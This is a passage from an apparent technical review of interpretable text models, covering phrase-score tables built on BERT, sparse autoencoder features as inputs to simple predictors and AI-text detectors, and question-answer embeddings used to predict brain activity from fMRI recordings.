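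The benefit does seem to come from longer phrases. A version of Aug-Linear restricted to single words averaged 83.0% accuracy over the four datasets, the same as plain n-grams, while the full version averaged 87.7%. Aug-Linear also kept improving as the researchers allowed longer phrases, whereas plain n-grams levelled off or got worse. This fits the explanation based on rare phrases, since the plain model has to fit another weight for each extra phrase and Aug-Linear doesn't.

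These results are now dated, especially the comparison with larger language models. Aug-Linear beat GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on all four datasets, but GPT-J was only prompted, while Aug-Linear was trained on thousands of labelled examples. GPT-3, also only prompted, was already slightly ahead of Aug-Linear on both film datasets, with 82.7% on Rotten Tomatoes and 90.5% on SST2. The comparison with fine-tuned BERT is fairer because both models were trained on the same labels.

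Without fine-tuning, BERT gave a better table than plain n-grams only on Rotten Tomatoes. The two tied on SST2, and BERT's table was 22 points worse on Emotion. BERT's general knowledge of language was therefore not enough to produce the published gains.

Fine-tuning BERT on the labels reshapes its vectors around the distinction the table has to draw, which makes $w$ easy to fit. The published tables therefore condense classifiers that researchers had already trained for each task, and in that respect resemble distillation in the original sense of copying. Anyone who builds a table this way also has a more accurate black box, so the reasons for using the table must be readability, speed or memory.

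### How transparent the table is

Singh and colleagues claim "complete transparency" for the finished model, and they are right about the arithmetic. Each score is exact and the scores add up to the prediction, so no second method has to approximate what the model did. The table also makes some faults easy to fix. A reader who finds a large positive score for "Spielberg" can set it to zero and know exactly how every prediction will change, though phrases such as "Spielberg film" have their own scores, which would also have to be set to zero.

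The full table is too long to read. For Rotten Tomatoes, it can include 16,631 single words, 93,921 two-word phrases and 147,426 three-word phrases. Dropping the three-word phrases that occur only once would still leave about 10,000 of them. Singh and colleagues found that tables can be pruned heavily without losing much accuracy. On the financial news and the tweets, removing the half of the scores closest to zero even improved models that used phrases of up to four words. Halving the Rotten Tomatoes table would still leave about 129,000 scores.

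A single prediction is easier to follow, but only for short texts. The eight-word Spielberg review contains 21 n-grams of up to three words, few enough for a reader to check, but a 200-word review contains 597. In practice, a reader would check the largest scores and trust the rest, even though many small scores can together outweigh the largest ones.

Individual rows are also easy to misread because phrases overlap. The entry for "not good" is −1.7, but adding "not good" to a review changes its score by −0.6, because the scores for "not" and "good" are also added. Singh and colleagues give the example of "not bad", which has a positive score although "not" and "bad" both have negative ones. A reader has to add all three scores to learn how the model treats the expression. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, argue more generally that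 additive models may be harder to interpret than their simple form suggests.

The table also doesn't show why a phrase gets its score. The difference between −1.7 for "not good" and −0.9 for another negative phrase depends on the coordinates of BERT's vectors, which have no names. With a plain n-gram model, a reader could at least go back to the training reviews that contain the phrase. In Aug-Linear, a score depends on every phrase in the training data, through $w$, and on everything that shaped the embedder.

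### Newer embedders

Singh and colleagues expected their method to improve as language models improved. The closest recent tests of this use tables of single words or word pieces, each with a fixed vector from a modern embedding model. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, Model2Vec, which feeds each word by itself into an embedding model called BGE-base, keeps the output, and then adjusts the vectors so that their average over a text is close to BGE-base's embedding of the whole text. To embed a new text, Model2Vec only has to look up the vectors and average them. *StaRSE* (2026) is a similar project for Russian.

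A logistic regression on these averages is again a table of scores, one per word. However, these models rescale each text's vector to length 1, which multiplies all the scores in a text by a factor that differs between texts. Each word's share of the total remains exact, but "good" no longer contributes the same amount to every review.

*Results*, published by Minish, the developer of Model2Vec, compares it with other methods on 15 datasets, using 1,000 training examples from each. A logistic regression averaged 70.8 on weighted word counts, 78.0 on Model2Vec's vectors, and 82.8 on BGE-base's embeddings of whole texts. Model2Vec's table of vectors recovered 60% of the difference between word counts and BGE-base, and it beat word counts on every dataset. It also processed about 150 times as many texts per second as BGE-base. On IMDB film reviews, the three scores were 80.4, 85.3 and 92.3,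 so the table recovered less of the difference. Part of the reason may be that a table of single words has no entry for "not good".

Unlike Aug-Linear's gains, these didn't require fine-tuning the vectors on the labels. The choice of embedder is probably part of the reason. In Minish's tests, raw word vectors from BGE-base, which its developers trained to embed texts, scored about four points higher on classification than raw vectors from plain BERT. The amount of labelled data may matter as well, because pretrained vectors help most when labels are few. On Emotion, word counts scored only 59.3 with 1,000 examples, whereas plain n-grams reached 89.0% with 16,000 in Singh and colleagues' experiments.

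To supply the missing context, Wada and colleagues ran 100 sentences containing each word through the embedding model GTE-base and averaged the word's vectors, rather than embedding the word alone. They then compressed the vectors and trained them to reproduce GTE-base's similarity scores for sentences. On 12 classification datasets, their best table averaged 68.0%, against 66.2% for Model2Vec and 77.2% for GTE-base. Averaging over contexts thus helped a little at most, and the table still scored nine points below GTE-base.

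Wada and colleagues also found that a better teacher doesn't always produce a better table. Moving from the small to the base version of GTE raised the table's classification accuracy from 63.9% to 67.3%. The large version was itself slightly more accurate than the base version, but its table reached only 65.4%. They suspect that the difference in size between teacher and student had become too great. A model that averages single words also ignores word order, whichever teacher it learns from.

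Another way to keep more context is to add up scores for larger pieces of text. *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) does this for hospital notes with a method called CALM. A fine-tuned language model processes each section of a note separately, such as present illness or allergies, and a small classifier turns each section's vector into a score. The prediction is the average of these scores plus an intercept. The language model can use all the context within a section, but no section can affect another's score.

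CALM loses little accuracy. Using Qwen3-8B to predict from admission notes whether patients would die in hospital, CALM had an AUC of 0.862, compared with 0.874 for the same model fine-tuned on whole notes. On a stricter measure, which penalises false alarms more heavily when deaths are rare, CALM scored 0.496 and the fine-tuned model scored 0.532. Adding terms for pairs of sections changed CALM's stricter score to between 0.482 and 0.504, depending on the settings. Training CALM to match both the true outcomes and the whole-note model's probabilities raised that score to between 0.512 and 0.517.

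But sections vary too much to list in advance, so CALM can't store their scores in a table and has to run the language model for every new patient. The reader can see how much each section contributed, but not how the model turned the section's text into a score. In one plot by K and colleagues, based on a version of the data that breaks each note into questions and answers, the model assigned different risks to "Room air" and "Room air (RA)", which mean the same thing. The separate scores made the inconsistency easy to spot but did not explain it.

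## Sparse autoencoder features as inputs to simple models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to combine the named inputs of a phrase table with a linear probe's use of the whole context. A phrase table ignores everything outside each phrase, and a linear probe's inputs have no names. An SAE converts vectors that the language model has computed in context into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero. If each active feature stands for something recognisable, such as a complaint about length, then people can read a predictor that is a short weighted sum of these features.

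### How an SAE rewrites an embedding

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out the form that researchers use for language models. An encoder turns the embedding $x$ into a vector of features $z$, and a decoder turns the features back into an approximation $\hat x$:

$$z=\operatorname{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

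Training sets the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature's activation is either zero or positive. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in the embedding space, and the decoder adds up these directions, each weighted by its feature's activation.

There can be more features than coordinates in the embedding. Without a further constraint, the network could then reproduce every embedding using features as meaningless as the original coordinates. Training therefore minimises

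$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, and the second adds up the activations and multiplies the total by $\lambda$. This L1 penalty pushes most features to zero. The idea behind it is that a large collection of texts covers a great many concepts, but any one text contains only a few. The SAE never sees a label such as "favourable".

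In an invented example, the Spielberg review has the embedding (1.0, 0.6), and the SAE has three features and no $b$ terms. "Complains about length" has the direction (1, 0), "names a director" has (0, 1), and "praises the acting" has (−1, 0). Activations of 1.0, 0.6 and 0 reproduce the embedding exactly, but so do 2.0, 0.6 and 1.0, because the extra complaint and the praise cancel out. The penalty rules out the second solution. With $\lambda=0.2$, the best activations are 0.9, 0.5 and 0, with a total loss of 0.30, compared with 0.32 for the exact reproduction. The penalty therefore also makes the nonzero activations slightly too small.

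A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries:

$$z=\operatorname{ReLU}\big(\operatorname{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}})\big)$$

With $k=2$, the example SAE can use activations of 1.0 and 0.6 and have no reconstruction error, but with $k=1$ it omits the director. The researcher now sets the number of active features directly, but nothing discourages large activations that cancel each other.

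Suppose a logistic regression gives the feature "complains about length" a weight of −1.2 and "names a director" a weight of +0.3. If their activations are 0.9 and 0.5, the score is −0.93 and the probability of a favourable review is 0.28. A reader can see both reasons for the prediction and can remove the "names a director" feature, just as they could remove a director's name from a phrase table.

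Rotating the embedding space makes a probe's weights unreadable but doesn't affect the SAE's features. If the encoder's weights rotate with the embeddings, the activations stay the same, since $(W_{\text{enc}}R^\top)(Rx)=W_{\text{enc}}x$, and the penalty and the top-$k$ rule apply only to the activations. But the SAE doesn't name the features. I made up the names in the example, and in practice a language model has to work them out.

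### From features to a short regression

Some researchers train an SAE on one embedding per text. Others use an SAE trained on the activations of single tokens inside a language model, so they have to reduce many feature vectors to one per text. They do this by taking either the last token's vector or each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text (max pooling).

An SAE may have thousands or even a million features, so the next step is to select a few. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* ranks each feature $j$ by how much its average activation differs between the positive training examples $T_1$ and the negative ones $T_0$:

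$$\left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{i\in T_1}z_{ij}-\frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{i\in T_0}z_{ij}\right|$$

The researchers fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to the top 16 or 128 features. They score each feature separately, so the top features may include several that all respond to enthusiasm.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) instead select features with the regression itself. They fit all the features at once with an L1 penalty on the regression weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. They adjust the penalty until the desired number of features remains, usually 20. When two features carry the same information, the penalty tends to keep only one.

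To name a selected feature, Movva and colleagues show GPT-4o ten texts on which the feature is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active, and ask for a concept that is present in the first group and absent from the second. They include the weakly active texts to prevent overly broad labels. They repeat this three times per feature, have a smaller model check each proposed label against 200 texts, and keep the label that best separates strong from weak activations.

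A larger SAE can produce more specific features to name. Movva and colleagues explain that, on restaurant reviews, a small SAE might learn one feature for any mention of price, whereas a larger one might learn separate features for high and low prices. They used 1,024 features, with 32 active at a time, for restaurant reviews, and 4,096 features for speeches in the US Congress.

### Finding concepts that predict an outcome

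Movva and colleagues call their method HypotheSAEs because its output is a list of hypotheses about what predicts an outcome. They tested it on predicting which of two headlines from the website Upworthy got more clicks, how many stars a Yelp restaurant review gave, and which party a congressional speech came from. The SAEs took embeddings from an OpenAI model as input.

In the final evaluation, GPT-4o-mini read each new text and decided whether each of the 20 concepts was present, and a regression predicted the outcome from these yes/no answers. Because this step didn't use the SAE features, a feature's predictive power couldn't make up for a wrong label.

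The HypotheSAEs paper compared its method with three others. BERTopic groups similar embeddings into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model name its internal units. HypoGeniC prompts a language model with labelled examples to generate hypotheses directly. A concept counted as significant if it still helped to predict the outcome alongside the other 19, after a correction for testing all 20. The Yelp column gives R², the share of the variation in star ratings that the concepts account for.

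| Method | Significant concepts, out of 60 | Headlines (AUC) | Yelp (R²) | Congress (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 45 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| NLParam | 24 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| BERTopic | 23 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| HypoGeniC | 20 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Headlines that mentioned being surprised or shocked got more clicks, while headlines containing a question for the reader got fewer. HypoGeniC did slightly better on Yelp, but it used concepts such as disappointment with the overall dining experience, which is nearly the same thing as the rating.

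More data may explain part of the advantage. HypotheSAEs learned from 200,000 Yelp reviews and 114,000 passages from speeches, whereas NLParam and HypoGeniC got at most 20,000 examples because they need a language model to read each one. Even with more data, HypotheSAEs took only 18 minutes and $1.29 on Congress, against about 15 hours and $70 for NLParam. On the headlines, where every method had the full training set, HypotheSAEs still produced 15 significant concepts, compared with 5 for the next best method.

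Movva and colleagues also ran their method without the SAE, selecting and labelling 20 raw coordinates of the embedding. This produced 30 significant concepts instead of 45, and the labels matched the coordinates much less well, with an average F1 of 0.55 compared with 0.84 for SAE features. Average predictive performance fell only from 0.717 to 0.706. The SAE therefore made the inputs more varied and much easier to describe, but made the predictions only slightly more accurate.

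Accuracy fell at different steps on different datasets. On the headlines, most of the loss came from replacing the embeddings with SAE features, which lowered the AUC by 0.08. On Yelp, switching to the features reduced accuracy only slightly, but replacing them with yes/no answers about their labels lowered R² by 0.06. On Congress, the only loss came from cutting 4,096 features to 20.

Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much a label can lose. Let $S$ be the difference in average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without a property. Then

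$$S_{\text{label}}\ge S_{\text{feature}}-\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\text{label absent}],\Pr[\text{feature silent}])}$$

where precision is how often the feature is active when the labelled concept is present, and recall is how often the concept is present when the feature is active. If both are 0.84 and the concept and the feature each occur in 10% of texts, the label can lose up to 0.16/0.9, or about 0.18. Most of the significant headline concepts had differences of only 0.09 to 0.16, so the guarantee is too loose to be of much use there. An experiment gives better evidence that labels matter. For the same 20 Yelp features, the best of ten candidate labels gave an R² of 0.76 and the worst gave 0.61.

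A well-labelled concept can still be a poor explanation of the outcome. The concept most strongly associated with Republican speeches was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Republicans held the majority in that Congress and ran its daily business, so the phrase probably indicates which party was in charge. This is the Spielberg problem again, but a reader can notice it here because the concept is in plain words.

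### SAE probes against ordinary probes

HypotheSAEs shows that SAE features can be readable, but it does not show that they make better inputs than the embedding. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tests whether they do on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. It mainly uses Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and takes the last token's activations from the 20th layer. The SAEs come from the public Gemma Scope collection. The competing methods use the activations directly and include logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and small neural networks.

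If researchers try many SAE probes and report whichever does best on the test data, some will win by luck. The researchers therefore imagined a practitioner with a "quiver" of methods who picks the one with the highest AUC on validation data and then measures its AUC on the test data. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added:

$$\Delta=\text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best of ordinary and SAE})-\text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best of ordinary})$$

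Suppose logistic regression has a validation AUC of 0.91 and an SAE probe has 0.92, so the practitioner picks the SAE probe. If the test AUC is then 0.90 for logistic regression and 0.89 for the SAE probe, including the SAE probe among the candidates has lowered the test AUC by 0.01.

With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected this, because a plain probe can find the right direction by itself when it has plenty of clean data. They thought that inputs resembling concepts might help under harder conditions, and tried four:

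- With scarce data, the number of training examples ranged from 1,024 down to 2.
- With unbalanced classes, between 5% and 95% of the examples were positive.
- With noisy labels, the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels.
- With shifted data, the test texts differed from the training texts, for example because they were in another language. This test covered eight tasks.

SAE probes brought no average improvement under any of the conditions. For noisy labels and shifted data, validation data could no longer guide the choice of probe, so the researchers compared one SAE probe with logistic regression, which did better on average in both cases. Results for the first three conditions were similar on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, performance showed a slight upward trend, too small to distinguish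 from chance.

This seemed to conflict with a 2024 report from the AI company Anthropic, in which SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary ones on a single dataset. That report used max pooling over all tokens. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* repeats this on a random sample of its tasks. SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of tasks when they used only the last token and on 19.6% with max pooling, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token.

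Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate isn't a fair remedy, since those maxima change whenever the axes rotate. The researchers instead gave the ordinary probe a way to choose which tokens to use:

$$\text{score}=\sum_t a_t\,(v^\top x_t),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{q^\top x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q^\top x_s}}$$

In the stronger ordinary probe, the vector $v$ scores each token's activations $x_t$ and the vector $q$ determines the token's weight $a_t$, so each token has an exact share of the score. When SAE probes and ordinary probes could both use either all tokens or only the last one, SAE probes won on 8.7% of tasks. More than half of their apparent wins had come from being compared with a weaker ordinary probe.

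### When a feature doesn't mean what its label says

Poor performance on shifted data was particularly disappointing, because a feature that represents a concept should still work when the wording changes. One of the 113 tasks is to detect the phrase "living room" in a text. A single SAE feature, labelled as mentions of living rooms or parlours, had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the text was translated into French. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and did not activate at all on the French one. The feature therefore represented something closer to the English expression than to the idea of a living room.

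The label was only slightly too broad, but it would have misled anyone who used it to predict how the feature behaves in French. The researchers also asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank eight features by how relevant their labels sounded to this task. The feature it ranked last, which was labeled as being about laboratory equipment, had the highest AUC on the French texts, though it was only 0.65.

Another label, "names of researchers and scientific authors", was wrong. Its feature predicted whether a place was in Italy with an AUC of 0.989. A regression that used this feature would be accurate, but the label would make its explanation nonsense. A third feature, supposedly about mathematical or programming notation, sorted news articles by topic with an AUC of 0.99. The researchers concluded that it was responding to the length of the text.

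Removing features with irrelevant labels improved performance on shifted data in two of three tasks, by 0.02 and 0.05. The shift had reduced performance by much more than that, mainly because even the relevant features didn't carry over to the new data.

### Known and unknown concepts

In response to such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would make SAE research a lower priority. Peng and colleagues, who include much of the HypotheSAEs team, argue that the negative results concern the wrong kind of task. In the 113 tasks, the researcher already knows the concept, such as "plays basketball", and wants to detect it. They argue that SAEs are useful when the researcher doesn't know which concepts matter and wants a list of candidates.

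Jiang, Sun and colleagues provide further evidence for this use in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and an existing SAE with 65,536 features, and took each feature's maximum activation over the tokens. Since most features already had labels, this amounts to checking every text for tens of thousands of properties at once. They compared two collections of texts by finding the features whose frequencies differed most. They found, for example, that the chatbot Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other models do. Prompting a language model to find such differences cost two to eight times as much and generally found smaller differences.

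In a test with known answers, Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE features revealed the combinations. A language model that received all the texts at once found them only some of the time, depending on their order. The method also worked on the training data of Tulu-3, an open language model, where the researchers noticed that certain maths prompts went together with answers containing "I hope it is correct". They then showed that Tulu-3 had learned to write the phrase in response to such prompts, and sometimes to similar coding prompts.

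SAE features were less convincing for grouping texts. Using only the features about reasoning style, Jiang and colleagues could group solutions to maths problems by how the writers explained them, whereas ordinary embeddings grouped them by the subject of the problem. But when a language model sorted solutions into three groups from the descriptions alone, its choices matched the SAE's grouping for 55% to 75% of the solutions in each group. The match was over 90% for two of the three groups based on ordinary embeddings.

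The distinction between known and unknown concepts partly reconciles the results. A probe with labelled examples doesn't need a list of concepts, because the labels are enough to find the relevant direction. Peng and colleagues correctly add that an SAE's imperfect reconstruction contains less information than the original embedding. But a linear probe can only use information that a weighted sum can extract, and the SAE's encoder is nonlinear, so its features could in principle make some information easier to use. The experiments show that this rarely happens.

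*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* includes two cases of discovery that pose a harder problem for Peng and colleagues' argument. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, an SAE feature for punctuation led the researchers to notice that the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. In CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another feature picked out sentences with the wrong label, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco", which the dataset labels grammatical. Nobody had specified either flaw in advance, yet ordinary logistic regression also revealed both. Peng and colleagues don't address these cases.

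I don't think the two cases refute them. The researchers first found both flaws with the SAE, and it is easier to find something with a plain probe when one knows what to look for. A plain probe also gives a single direction, which may mix several cues that an SAE would list separately. In CoLA, the single SAE feature judged the mislabelled sentences better than logistic regression did, perhaps because the SAE had never learned from the wrong labels. Movva and colleagues made the fairest comparison by running otherwise identical searches with and without the SAE, which found 45 and 30 concepts respectively. An SAE is therefore a better tool for discovery, though not the only one.

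Someone who wants a transparent predictor knows the label but not the readable reasons for it. Peng and colleagues give a good argument for using an SAE to find those reasons, but this doesn't recover any accuracy that the predictor loses by relying on them. They also point out that once a concept has a name, researchers can check for it directly in each text without the SAE, as HypotheSAEs does. An unreliable feature is then less of a problem, because these checks will show if the concept doesn't predict the outcome.

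### Keeping only the features with good labels

In some uses the features stay in the finished predictor, so their labels have to be right. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built detectors of AI-written text that a teacher or an editor could inspect. They had a language model label each feature and then predict from the label alone how active the feature would be on 50 documents. They kept only features whose predicted and actual rankings of the documents had a correlation of at least 0.7, and fitted an L1-penalized logistic regression to those.

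They tried three versions, all based on the small model Gemma-2-2B. The first used the original model and existing SAEs. The second adapted the SAEs to the kind of text being classified. The third fine-tuned Gemma into a detector, then adapted the SAEs to the fine-tuned model. The table compares their AUCs with those of the fine-tuned detector and of a classifier based on over 930 linguistic features, such as punctuation and parts of speech. The last two columns are for texts from different sources than the training data.

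| Detector | Familiar texts | COLING test set | RAID test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma, a black box | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| SAE features of fine-tuned Gemma | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.920 |
| SAE features of original Gemma, adapted SAEs | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| SAE features of original Gemma, existing SAEs | 0.952 | 0.882 | 0.930 |
| Linguistic features | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |

Classifiers using SAE features from the fine-tuned detector nearly matched the detector on familiar texts, but also did poorly on the COLING test set. Classifiers using features from the original model did worse on familiar texts and better on that test set. The comparison includes no ordinary linear probe on the original model's activations, so this improvement may come from leaving the language model unchanged rather than from the SAE. The result is therefore not clearly an exception to the negative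 results. Dugan and colleagues say the main benefit of such classifiers is interpretability.

Requiring good labels lowered the AUC on the COLING test set from 0.942 to 0.882 with the existing SAEs, but only from 0.959 to 0.953 with the adapted ones.

The labels show what the detectors rely on. In a separate set of scientific peer reviews, one feature was active on double colons after bold section headings, which appeared in 11 human reviews and over 54,000 GPT-4o reviews. Others were active on the words "potential" and "thorough". On general text, the version with existing SAEs relied heavily on signs of the subject or source, such as software licences. Dugan and colleagues let the user decide which of these signals are legitimate evidence, since a formatting habit may be a real mark of AI writing or an accident of the dataset.

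A label can score high and still be too broad. If a feature is active on "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" never appears anywhere else in the documents, the label "the word Tom" will get a perfect score. In an informal check that turned labels into text patterns, about half of the labels were almost exactly right and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

### Whether a second SAE finds the same features

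SAE training starts from random numbers, so two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features. Two researchers may then explain the same prediction differently, and neither can claim to have listed the concepts in the embedding. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, cite Paulo and Belrose's finding that only about 30% of features recurred when they retrained an SAE on Llama-3-8B. Delisle and Tan count a feature as recurring if its direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature in the other SAE, meaning the two are within about 45 degrees of each other. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular, so such a match would hardly ever occur by chance.

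In GPT-2 and four other models, Delisle and Tan found that important features recur less often across SAEs than the rest. They ranked features by how much removing each one from the reconstruction harmed the language model's predictions. On average, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second SAE, compared with an expected 27 or so for 50 randomly chosen features.

They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates, often at particular tokens. Because of these values, a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they tested. An SAE that keeps the $k$ largest entries can rebuild this direction in many ways. For example, it can reproduce the activation (10, 0) with one feature that has direction (1, 0) and an activation of 10, or with two features that have directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) and activations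 of 6.25 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Which solution the SAE learns depends on its random initialization.

Removing one feature of the pair leaves (5, −3.75). The second coordinate should be zero, so the language model receives a large error in a direction absent from the original activation. Both features therefore look very important, even though a different SAE might contain neither. In four models, breaking this kind of cancellation could reproduce at least 88% of the average harm from removing a top-50 feature.

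The same direction distorts the usual measure of how well an SAE reconstructs its input. If $w$ is the dominant direction's share of the variance, then

$$\text{total error}=w\cdot\text{error along it}+(1-w)\cdot\text{error elsewhere}$$

where each error is a share of the variance in question. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction holds about 99.9% of the variance, so even large errors elsewhere hardly count. The SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction, where most of what distinguishes one text from another presumably lies.

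An L1 penalty on the activations helps because it favors the single feature in the example, which needs a total activation of 10, over the pair, which needs 12.5. With such a penalty, 95% of the top 50 features in GPT-2 recurred, up from 6%. Delisle and Tan also propose removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

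Massive activations probably don't explain why SAE probes performed worse than ordinary ones. In Gemma-2-9B, the source of most of those results, about 90% of the top 50 features recurred without correction. Those features were ranked by their importance to the language model's own predictions, so the 90% figure may not hold for features chosen to predict a film review's verdict.

The correction also does not make SAE features stable in general. Even with the dominant direction handled separately, between 44% and 68% of all features recurred. Anyone who explains predictions with SAE features would benefit from training the SAE several times and checking which features recur. This is quick for a small SAE on text embeddings, since the whole HypotheSAEs procedure took less than 20 minutes on the congressional speeches.

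## Embeddings made of answers to yes/no questions

In QA-Emb, a method from Benara and colleagues, a language model answers a list of yes/no questions about a text, and the answers, written as ones and zeros, are the text's embedding. Researchers therefore name each feature before computing it, whereas with a sparse autoencoder they get the feature first and have to find a name for it afterwards, and that name may be wrong.

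Suppose the three questions about the Spielberg review are "Does the reviewer complain about the length?", "Does the review name a director?" and "Does the reviewer praise the acting?" The answers are yes, yes and no, so the embedding is (1, 1, 0). With invented weights of −1.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the score is −0.9 and the probability of a favourable review is 0.29. Anyone who disagrees with an answer can change it and recompute the prediction. The method uses only the language model's answers, so it also works with commercial models whose activations are secret.

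### Choosing the questions

QA-Emb leaves the language model's parameters alone, so fitting the embedding means choosing the questions. Benara and colleagues look for the set $Q$ that solves

$$\min_{Q}\;\left[\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert Y^{(i)}-\theta^\top v_Q(X^{(i)})\big\rVert+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2\right]$$

where $X^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th text, $Y^{(i)}$ is the outcome to predict, $v_Q$ is the vector of answers to the questions in $Q$, and $\theta$ holds the regression weights. The inner minimum is an ordinary penalised regression, which is easy once the answers exist.

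The outer minimum is taken over all possible questions, and finding it exactly is impractical. No derivative shows how to reword "Does the text mention time?" into a slightly better question, and testing each new question requires running the language model on every text in the data. Even with a fixed list of 674 questions, there are more than 10<sup>50</sup> ways to choose 29 of them.

Benara and colleagues therefore used a heuristic. They gave GPT-4 six prompts, which produced 674 questions. Some prompts asked for questions about first-person stories, one asked for sentence properties that neuroscience and psychology suggest might matter, and another showed example sentences and questions already on the list. They then pruned the list with an elastic net, a regression with L1 and L2 penalties. The resulting set may be far from the best possible one, because it can include only questions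 that GPT-4 proposed.

### Predicting brain activity

Benara and colleagues built QA-Emb for a problem in neuroscience, where the model's purpose is to explain. Three people each listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow, recorded their brain activity. The recordings cover about 100,000 small regions, called voxels, in each person's brain. Each person heard 79 or 82 stories used for training, with 27,449 time points in all, and two more used for testing, with 639 time points.

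At every word, two language models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B, answered each question about the ten most recent words. The researchers averaged the two models' answers, so an entry can be a fraction when the models disagree. Blood flow reacts a few seconds late, so the regression also received delayed copies of the answers. The researchers compressed each person's recordings to 100 components, predicted those, and converted the predictions back to voxels. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity in a voxel, averaged over all voxels.

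QA-Emb reached a mean correlation of 0.116, which was 26% higher than Eng1000, 5% higher than BERT's embeddings and 7% lower than the best LLaMA model. Eng1000 is an established readable baseline whose 985 numbers measure how often a word appears near particular other words. The pattern was similar in all three people.

For one person, the researchers also tested how few questions a model needs. A model with only 29 questions scored 0.122, compared with 0.118 for the older readable baseline, which uses all 985 Eng1000 features. For the same person, the full question list scored about 0.14 and the best LLaMA embedding about 0.155, so the short list scored about a fifth lower than the LLaMA embedding. Lengthening an already long list helped little, as going from 376 questions to 674 raised the three-person average from 0.111 to 0.116.

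Some of the fitted weights match earlier findings in neuroscience. The question about physical settings has large weights in brain areas known to respond to places, and the weights for "Is the sentence grammatically complex?" resemble the known language network. The pattern of weights for physical actions has no strong basis in earlier research, so it could be a new discovery or a chance result of using these stories.

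### What so low a correlation means

The correlation of 0.116 is an average over the whole brain, most of which may hardly respond to the content of a story. In a single voxel, a correlation of 0.116 would mean that the model accounts for 1.3% of the variation, but individual voxels could be far from the average. For example, if a fifth of the voxels had a correlation of 0.5 and the rest 0.02, the average would be 0.116. In related work with language-model embeddings, *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (2024) analyses only voxels with correlations above 0.15, and many of those correlations exceed 0.7.

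Noise also lowers the score. A recording contains scanner noise and activity unrelated to the story, which no model of the story could predict. If a share $\rho$ of a voxel's variation would recur whenever the person heard the same story, the highest possible correlation is

$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{\rho}$$

With $\rho=0.25$, a perfect model would score 0.5, so a model that scores 0.3 reaches 60% of this ceiling. *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) divides its correlations by the ceiling and leaves out voxels where the ceiling is below 0.4. Benara and colleagues report raw correlations over all voxels, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

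A low average therefore doesn't indicate failure, but it makes small differences hard to trust. The 5% advantage over BERT is a difference of about 0.005, while changing only the number of delayed copies lowered the average for one layer of LLaMA-2 7B from 0.115 to 0.094. The advantage over Eng1000, about 0.024, is more convincing.

The same caution applies to a stronger claim from some of the same researchers. Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, turned theories about what brain areas respond to into questions, and report that 35 of them predict brain activity better than existing baselines. Microsoft's *automated brain explanations* extends this to black-box models. A long critique in *Open reviews* (2026) accepts that the 35 questions are about as good as language-model embeddings and easier to interpret,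 but finds the evidence that they are better shaky:

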